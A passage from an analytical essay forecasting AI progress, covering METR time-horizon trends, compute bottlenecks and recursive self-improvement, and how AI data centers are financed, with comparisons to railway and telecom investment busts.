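The trend has become much faster since the paper appeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 6.2 times as long, or 2.6 doublings away. The table gives the waiting time from late November 2026 for this and two other milestones, all at 50% reliability.

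| Task length | Doublings needed | Trend continues | Compute growth halves now | Compute growth halves in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 19 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 45 months | 31 months |

If compute growth halves now, month-long tasks arrive around June 2028 instead of September 2027, and year-long tasks around August 2030 instead of October 2028. These delays are about half as long as they would be with seven-month doublings. The timing of the slowdown also matters more than it did. A slowdown in 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projections depart from the trend, would come too late to affect month-long tasks, whereas the 2025 forecast had it delaying them by four years.

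The halving rule probably overstates the delay in the first year or two, because it assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth. In the model, this adjustment takes months. If λ and β are both 1 and compute had been growing fourfold a year, halving compute growth now delays month-long tasks to about 15 months from now in the model, compared with 19 under the rule, and year-long tasks to about 39 months, compared with 45.

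A company can also keep its training runs growing by giving experiments a smaller share of its compute. Suppose that final training runs take 10% of research compute, as Epoch AI's researchers estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and that the company quadruples the compute for these runs each year while its total research compute only doubles. The horizon's growth rate then falls by a little under 30% in the first year, instead of by half. But after three years, the training runs would take up 80% of research compute, leaving at most 20% for experiments.

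The current length of the horizon is also uncertain. METR's older set of tasks contained none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks help, but the estimates still depend on how long a small number of people took to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move every date in the "trend continues" column by a little over four months.

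Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This might have made some of the earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the recent speed-up, because the horizon was already about an hour in March 2025. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, Fithian finds that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the extrapolation requires, but the data contain little evidence about month-long tasks.

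A 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks might also correspond to a much shorter horizon on office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take 18 months on the current trend and three years if compute growth halves. Even these estimates could be too optimistic, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

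### Did compute growth speed up too?

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of research compute, and the two used to grow at about the same rate, research compute should now also be growing about tenfold a year.

Something other than faster compute growth almost certainly raised the horizon's growth rate, and the model as written does not include it. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Its research compute probably grew less than threefold in 2025, because research fell from roughly 70% of its compute spending to about half. The world's stock of compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

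One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and trains it on the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures of capability, which seems to have begun around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025. He noted that 2025 had brought no very large jumps, even with much more reinforcement learning.

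The effect of a compute slowdown depends on whether the gain is permanent. Reinforcement learning may have permanently raised s, so that each doubling of effective compute now lengthens the horizon more than it used to. The halving rule would then still work, starting from the faster trend. But some of the gain could be temporary. A company that starts with 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving compute from other kinds of training. Once reinforcement learning uses half of the total, its compute can grow only slightly faster than the total. The horizon's growth would then slow even if investors kept paying for more chips, and the "trend continues" column in the table would be too optimistic.

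The gains also seem concentrated in work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs this kind of judgment, so the time horizon could keep growing quickly without research speeding up to match.

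Researcher labor may also contribute to the horizon's growth. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E in the second equation with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α, the weight on labor, is about 0.67 at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that rate, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They note that a company short of money would probably cut hiring along with chip purchases, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

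Hiring can't explain the recent acceleration, though. Given fourfold annual compute growth and the appendix's other numbers, research labor would have to grow roughly fortyfold a year to double the horizon's growth rate. No company hires people that fast, but a company might be able to add AI labor at that rate.

The best evidence on AI labor comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to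 AI assistance.

The estimate is unreliable. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, this explanation, if correct, would undermine the halving rule the most, because AI that improves AI might eventually need little new compute.

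### Can AI research outrun its compute?

AI research needs labor to come up with ideas and compute to run the experiments that test them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve. They are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough researchers can make up for missing compute. The table shows how much total research effort increases when a company adds labor but no compute, if both inputs start at the same level and have equal weight.

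| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

One reason to think labor can replace experiments is that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. The main reason to doubt it is that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so companies need to test them near full scale, which gets more expensive as models grow.

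*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, so a large resulting increase in compute per employee would indicate that the two are substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

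The two estimates come from the same 27 observations, so the answer depends almost entirely on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-scale experiments in advance, which is the quantity the second estimate is about. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

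Newer evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress doubled. Training compute also contributes to that progress and was not growing unusually fast, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, the pace of algorithmic progress scales with the square root of research labor, so that labor must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

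This is some evidence against strong complementarity. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labor can at most double research effort, which is the bottom of Cotra's range. But this holds only if Anthropic's compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's research compute probably didn't stay fixed as its researchers sped up, because a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this equation, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times the labor if compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5 times as much of each if both increased together. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of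 the acceleration once the extra research compute is included, compared with METR's 80%. On this view, Anthropic would have accelerated much less without more compute.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't settle the question from the published report.

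AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as one that continues without any growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms change how hard the next idea is to find, and they make the AI that helps to find it more capable. Progress accelerates by itself only if these two effects together mean that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes further improvements arrive more than 1% faster.

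Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%, which would double it every five points. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or a doubling every eight points. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and add that the figure has been rising. Limits other than compute could also keep it down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as complementary tasks, some of which only people can do, so cheaper AI labor helps less until AI can do those tasks too.

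Below the threshold, the halving rule can survive even if AI does all the research. Suppose that the supply of AI researchers grows with effective compute, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's model, and that σ is 1. Algorithms then settle at a growth rate of

g_A = g ÷ (β/λ − α)

With λ/β at 0.95 and α at 0.67, algorithms grow about 2.6 times as fast as compute if AI does the research. With human researchers and compute growing fourfold a year, they grow only about half as fast as compute. Switching from human to AI researchers would therefore more than double the horizon's growth rate, an increase similar to the one since 2025. That rate would still be proportional to compute growth, g, so halving g would halve it.

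The formula breaks down when α reaches β/λ, because progress then feeds on itself. At σ = 1, the estimated α of 0.67 is well below the estimated β/λ of 1.05. If labor can replace compute more easily than at σ = 1, an explosion requires only that λ/β exceed 1, and the estimate of 0.95 is too close to 1 to tell whether it does. If labor and compute are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

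Slower compute growth can therefore delay an intelligence explosion, even if it can't stop one that has begun. If AI must be able to complete year-long tasks before its research becomes self-sustaining, halving compute growth now would postpone that point by almost two years. The same cut made a few months after that point might have little effect.

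## How AI data centers are financed and what could stop the money

Until recently, the companies that spend the most on AI compute could pay for it out of their own earnings, so lenders had little influence on how fast it grew. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025, and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. The 2026 total is the first to exceed the cash their operations bring in. West (2026), in June testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Outside investors, who can refuse, would have to supply the rest.

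Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data center campus using 1 GW of power costs about $41 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for chips and other computing equipment, and one-third for buildings and power. The buildings should last for decades, while the chips lose much of their value within a few years, so different companies often finance the two parts.

### One data center, from site to rent

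A single data center project can involve several companies, as Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Lake Mariner shows. Lake Mariner is one of five data centers under development for Anthropic. The developer, TeraWulf, controls the site and sponsors the project companies that own the buildings. These companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest to pay for construction. Another company, Fluidstack, rents the finished buildings on a ten-year lease with options for ten more years, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the equipment.

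Anthropic leases the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only to buy them and lease them out. Investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs agreed to lend the company $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for Anthropic's data centers. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. The lenders release the loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion scheduled for release by summer 2027. Much of the compute that Anthropic adds next year therefore depends on loans that investors agreed to before credit tightened in the autumn.

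If Fluidstack stops paying rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this promise, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The promise takes effect for each building only when that building's lease begins, so until then the lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to finish construction.

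If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom, which supplies them, can take over the lease or arrange a sale. The proceeds go first to the holders of the $30 billion of senior debt, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to $29 billion. The holders of the $4.5 billion of junior debt get only what is left. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would receive $15 billion from the sale and $15 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would lose everything.

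### Who can borrow, and at what price

Cash-rich cloud companies can borrow cheaply, but they don't always want the debt on their own books. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a 2 GW data center that costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to the private-credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion at 6.58%. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five successive four-year leases and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the owners put the property up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed price.

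The lenders get something close to a 20-year commitment from Meta, yet current accounting rules let Meta leave the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet. Meta pays for this arrangement through higher rent, because the joint venture's interest rate is at least one percentage point above what Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The extra interest comes to over $5 billion over the life of the debt. The credit rating agency Moody's estimates that the large cloud companies have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion isn't on their balance sheets. Because their reported debts leave out that $660 billion, these companies look able to borrow more than they safely can.

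CoreWeave is the best-known "neocloud", a company that specializes in renting out AI chips. It has no older business whose income could pay its debts if demand for those chips falls. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) relays New York Times reporting that CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more, while customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI rent its capacity for shorter periods. If those customers leave or negotiate lower prices, CoreWeave still owes the full rent.

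Those contracts are good security for a loan while they last. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries about 7% interest, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. CoreWeave pays for its next data centers with ordinary bonds, and buyers now want yields of 15% to 16%.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and couldn't raise money on this scale alone, so they depend on other companies' credit. Anthropic relies on Google and Broadcom, while OpenAI relies partly on Oracle and on SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls. SB Energy needs $174 billion to fulfill contracts worth $430 billion, most of them with OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures that Parekh cites. It has not yet completed a data center. Repayment of loans to SB Energy therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's future revenue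 and fundraising.

The table compares interest rates on some of these debts. They date from different months, so small differences mean little.

| Debt | Interest rate | What protects the lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chips, largest senior part | 5.75% | First claim on the chips, and Broadcom's guarantee |
| Meta's Hyperion | 6.58% | Meta's leases and price guarantee |
| Most of CoreWeave's debt | About 7% | Contracts with highly rated customers |
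| Lake Mariner's buildings | 7.75% | TeraWulf's commitment to finish, and Google's support for the rent |
| Anthropic's chips, junior part | 8.5% | Anthropic's payments, and whatever the chips fetch beyond the senior debt |
| CoreWeave's ordinary bonds | 15% to 16% | CoreWeave's general ability to pay |

### Circular financing

Financing is circular when a supplier gives money or guarantees to a customer, who uses them to buy the supplier's products. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave and owns 11% of it, according to *I primi scricchiolii dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Lubello, 2026). In September 2025, Nvidia also signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy, through early 2032, data center capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. An analysis from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the deal as Nvidia underwriting the value of its own hardware, which made the chips acceptable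 to banks as collateral.

A simplified example shows why this worries investors. A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit without receiving any outside money. In effect, it has traded chips that cost it $3 billion for a stake in its customer. That may be an excellent trade if the AI company's own customers pay enough for its services, but the $10 billion in sales is poor evidence that they will.

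Support from a supplier isn't necessarily a bad sign, because Google and Broadcom know far more than an insurance company does about what a used TPU is worth and who might want it. But their guarantees would lose value just when lenders needed them. If Anthropic couldn't pay because demand for AI had collapsed, the used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling too. Spreading loans across ten such projects wouldn't reduce this risk much, since the same collapse would probably hurt all of them.

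### Epoch AI's case study and the credit squeeze

Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's build-out that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading AI companies. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the build-out in November 2025. Investors still lent nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. They even accepted $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's guarantee, in return for an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest. The missing guarantee probably accounts for only part of that extra interest, because these lenders are also repaid last.

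Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 GW of equipment through 2028. At the first deal's price, this would cost nearly $700 billion, and guarantees in the same proportion could expose Broadcom to more than $500 billion. Investors accepted a $29 billion guarantee from Broadcom, but that is weak evidence that they would accept guarantees almost twenty times as large.

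Credit tightened within weeks of the study. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. JPMorgan's chief executive confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus fell to stressed levels, a sign that investors doubted full repayment. In October, CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week, and its bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss its obligations.

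Safer borrowers also had to pay more. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on the highest-rated data center bonds rose from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7% in November, and that bank analysts expect new bonds to become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%. A year earlier, one developer had asked lenders for 150% financing because the building would be worth more once tenants started paying rent (Fortune, *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, 2025).

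The fall from June to September probably overstates how much financing tightened. Monthly totals vary widely because individual deals are so large, and one more deal the size of Anthropic's chip financing would have more than doubled September's figure. By late October, AI borrowing had helped push corporate bond sales past their pandemic-era record, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also warned that AI financing was becoming more complex, circular and opaque, which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread.

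Higher interest rates alone would not slow compute growth much. A company that borrows the full $41 billion for a 1 GW campus, repaying the equipment loan over five years and the rest over 20, pays about $8.0 billion a year at 7% interest and $10.3 billion at 15%. More than doubling the rate raises the payments by only about 30%, because most of the money goes to repaying the five-year equipment loan. With a fixed yearly budget, the company could afford almost a quarter less compute at the higher rate. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's compute stock grows enough to make up that difference in under three months.

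If lenders refused to lend at any interest rate, it would matter much more. Mills reports that debt now pays for about a third of AI capex. If that debt disappeared and nothing replaced it, capex would drop by about a third. Since hyperscaler capex has been growing 70% a year, the drop would return it to roughly its level nine months earlier. Further growth would then depend on the companies' earnings and how much shareholders were willing to contribute.

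So far, Epoch AI's conclusion has held up for Anthropic, which had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The squeeze has mainly hurt companies with large debts or with large plans and less certain income. SB Energy has paused its stock market listing, and Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 GW of planned capacity. But Anthropic's exceptional growth makes it a favorable test case. OpenAI seems more exposed, because companies that lenders now distrust are building much of its planned capacity.

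Slow construction can also stop the financing. Nscale, a British data center company, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, but Parekh reports that Anthropic can end it if a major project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with almost 500,000 planned. A lender might therefore turn Nscale down even if it has no doubts about AI.

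### Can revenue pay for the next round?

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry needs about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return on the build-out. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn around $100 billion a year, which would have to grow by roughly 80% annually to reach the target, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue by then. This comparison is somewhat unfair because anything built in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of its revenue after 2030.

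OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May, and Mills reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third.

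Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through partners, and OpenAI's $50 billion figure does not. The $70 billion widely reported for OpenAI in September had been adjusted to match Anthropic's method, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Comparing the unadjusted figures makes OpenAI look considerably smaller relative to Anthropic than it is.

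*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that AI revenue growth will slow as the industry gets larger. Erdil estimates that people who could do their jobs remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and assumes AI would bring in that much revenue once it could do all of that work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had risen by a fixed amount, about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries.

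Erdil thinks a path between these two is most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has grown about a tenth as fast since. His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years.

The same slowdown can be applied to the $3.7 trillion target, which is 5.2 doublings from $100 billion. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, each one takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The table shows when revenue would reach the target, starting from September 2026.

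| Time to the next doubling | Constant growth rate | Growth rate falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2029 | 2033 |
| 12 months | 2031 | 2039 |

Even if the next doubling took six months, Erdil's slowdown would make the industry narrowly miss the 2032 target. Lenders could probably tolerate a one-year delay. But if the next doubling took a year, revenue would arrive seven years late, long after most of the chips bought today had become obsolete.

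Revenue has grown much faster in 2026 than Erdil's argument implies. OpenAI's revenue doubled between February and September, and Anthropic's grew fivefold in the first five months of the year. Erdil had also observed that revenue per chip hadn't increased since ChatGPT appeared, so the industry could earn more only by adding chips. OpenAI's growth fits that pattern, because the world's compute stock also doubles about every seven months. Anthropic can't have built five times as much capacity in five months, so it must have earned more from each chip or moved chips from research to serving paying customers.

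But Anthropic's growth has since slowed from about 39% a month to about 14%. That is a sharper slowdown than 30% per doubling, and OpenAI's growth has stalled for now. The recent figures therefore support Erdil's claim that growth slows with size, even though he greatly underestimated how fast the industry would grow before slowing.

Some forecasters reach a similar conclusion from the cost of the largest training systems. A leading system cost about $5 billion in 2024 and about $25 billion in 2026. On that trend, one would cost around $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. They argue that companies might barely afford the 2028 system, but nobody could pay for its successor unless AI had become a transformative commercial success, with revenue on the scale of wages rather than software subscriptions. Without that success, spending would level off around 2029, and compute would grow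 only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which they put at about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems are on course to become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. If chipmakers gave up most of their profit margins, the increase would arrive only two or three years sooner.

Current revenue makes the 2030 system look less far-fetched. A company that borrowed $770 billion at 7%, on the same repayment terms as the 1 GW campus above, would owe about $150 billion a year. If it could spend half its revenue on these payments, it would need revenue of $300 billion a year, six times what OpenAI earns now. OpenAI would reach that by mid-2030 even with Erdil's slowdown, if its next doubling took no more than a year.

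That is still a generous assumption for a company that loses money. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Lenders would also have to provide most of the $770 billion before the system earned anything.

The next step would be much harder to finance. On the same trend, a leading system would cost over $4 trillion in 2032 and require about $1.6 trillion in annual revenue, while OpenAI's annual revenue would be less than $500 billion. On these assumptions, spending would fall below its trend between 2030 and 2032, one to three years later than the cost argument implies.

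## What happened after earlier technology investment busts

Investors have pulled back from promising technologies several times before, and the results give some idea of what a fall in AI investment would do. Accounts of these busts tend to lump together investors' losses, reduced construction and slower technical progress. A timeline forecast is about the pace of progress, which investors' losses affect only if companies build less as a result and progress depends on that construction.

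The British railway mania of the 1840s is the largest case relative to the size of the economy. Companies paid for new lines by selling shares to individual investors, with almost no government money. A smaller mania came before it, in the 1830s. In the late 1990s, US telecom companies spent heavily on fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Traffic was only doubling each year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies investment manias, explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* AI research has also had busts, known as AI winters, when funders withdrew after disappointing results. *AI winter*, an encyclopedia article, dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

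The table compares these cases. The railway figures come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), and the telecom figures from the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) by USTelecom, the industry's trade association. The figures for information technology (IT) as a whole come from Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004). Spending is not adjusted for inflation.

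| Boom | Peak yearly spending | Fall | Years to regain the peak | Assets afterwards | Technology afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | £11.0 million in 1839, 2.0% of UK GDP | 56% in four years | 6 | Lines became profitable | Kept improving |
| British railways, 1840s | £43.9 million in 1847, 7.3% of UK GDP | 70% in three years, 79% in nine | More than 13 | Nearly all lines stayed in use | Kept improving |
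| US telecom | $118.1 billion in 2000, 1.2% of US GDP | 52% in three years | More than 24 | Most new fiber sat unused for years | Kept improving, but more slowly |
| All US business IT, including telecom's | $401.6 billion in 2000, 3.9% of US GDP | 17% in one year | 3, adjusted for prices | Companies kept using the equipment | Kept improving, in some areas more slowly |
| AI research, 1970s and 1980s | About 0.002% of US GDP for one large US program | Unknown | Unknown | Specialized AI computers lost their market | Kept improving |

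The AI industry now spends nearly 1% of world output, but this isn't comparable with these figures because it is a share of the whole world's output. The $800 billion that the five largest cloud companies expect to spend in 2026 is about 2.5% of US GDP, although some of it is spent abroad or on other equipment. By that measure, the AI build-out is already about twice as large as the telecom boom but only a third as large as the railway mania.

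### Construction fell late, and then by more than half

British railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845. Parliament had to authorize each new line because the companies needed the power to make landowners sell. Authorizations peaked at 4,538 miles in 1846 and fell to 8 miles in 1850. Spending peaked in 1847, and companies opened the most track, about 1,400 miles, in 1848. Odlyzko explains that companies kept building after the investments had turned bad because a finished line would earn at least a small return, while an abandoned one would earn nothing.

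The railway network grew by 68% between 1847 and 1850, even as yearly spending fell by 70%. The bust showed in the network's growth rate, which fell from 35% in 1848 to 13% in 1849, 10% in 1850 and 4% in 1851. Someone who tracked only miles of railway would have noticed little until about four years after shares peaked.

Owners of half-built data centers would have the same reason to finish them. But chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost, and an owner who hasn't yet committed to buying this equipment can finish the building and leave it empty. AI construction could therefore stop faster than railway construction did.

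Telecom spending also fell after a delay, though the length of the delay is uncertain. USTelecom's figures show spending falling only 6% in 2001 and then 35% in 2002. Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds that publicly traded telecom companies already cut spending by 25% in 2001. In 2002 they spent $49 billion, 60% less than in 2000. In Europe, Lightwave's *Pan-European fiber deployment to decrease sharply in 2002* (2002) reported that carriers laid a record 57,000 kilometers of long-distance fiber routes in 2001 and that analysts expected a tenth as much the next year.

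The length of the recovery depends heavily on how broadly the industry is defined. US telecom companies invested $89.6 billion in 2024, still less than in 2000, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). They came closest to the 2000 level in 2022, with $102.4 billion, and the gap is larger after adjusting for inflation. But business IT investment as a whole, adjusted for falling prices, passed its 2000 level within three years. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the drop in IT spending in 2001. The rest of the economy had cut back much less and soon started buying again.

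The price-adjusted figure is more useful for an AI forecast, which depends on how much computing the money buys. In Doms's data, computer prices fell about 14% a year from 2000 to 2003, so a company with a flat budget could buy more computing each year. Telecom spending also understates how much capacity companies added, because fiber equipment kept improving.

After the 1840s mania, railway spending stayed near £10 million a year through the 1850s, and in 1860 it was still only a quarter of its 1840s peak. According to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024), another boom then added roughly 5,000 miles to a 10,000-mile network in a decade. Total investment was about the same as in the 1840s mania, but smaller relative to the economy. After the boom collapsed in 1866 and 1867, the network took until about 1914 to gain the next 5,000 miles. Most places that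 could support a railway already had one by the time of the collapse, so wary investors were not the only reason for the slow recovery.

A given percentage fall sets spending back by fewer years if it has been growing faster. Telecom spending fell by half after its 2000 peak, returning to roughly its 1996 level. Hyperscaler capex has been growing 70% a year, so the same fall would return it to its level only about 16 months earlier.

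### Investors can lose money on assets that everyone uses

An index of British railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) argues that the main problem was that the new lines cost 50% to 100% more than promoters had promised and brought in less revenue. Popular accounts blame fraud instead. Across the industry, yearly revenue per mile fell by 40% between 1845 and 1850.

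Hardly any of the railway lines went unused, so the railways show that busy assets can still be terrible investments if they cost too much or customers pay too little. This weakens a common defense of AI spending, that AI chips are scarce and busy while most of the fiber laid in the 1990s carried nothing. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) notes that less than 1% of the rentable data center space in Northern Virginia was empty in 2024, though many companies outside the AI industry leave their own AI chips idle more than half the time.

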